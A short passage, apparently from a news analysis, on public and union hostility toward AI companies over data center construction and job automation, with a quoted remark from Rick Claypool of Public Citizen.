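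The best evidence that AI mattered politically is that its richest supporters became cautious. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that tracks corporate influence, told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and products that threaten to automate jobs. Unions may have contributed to that hostility, but so did the companies' predictions about replacing workers and the neighbors who organized against data centers, sometimes over the objections of the local electricians' union.
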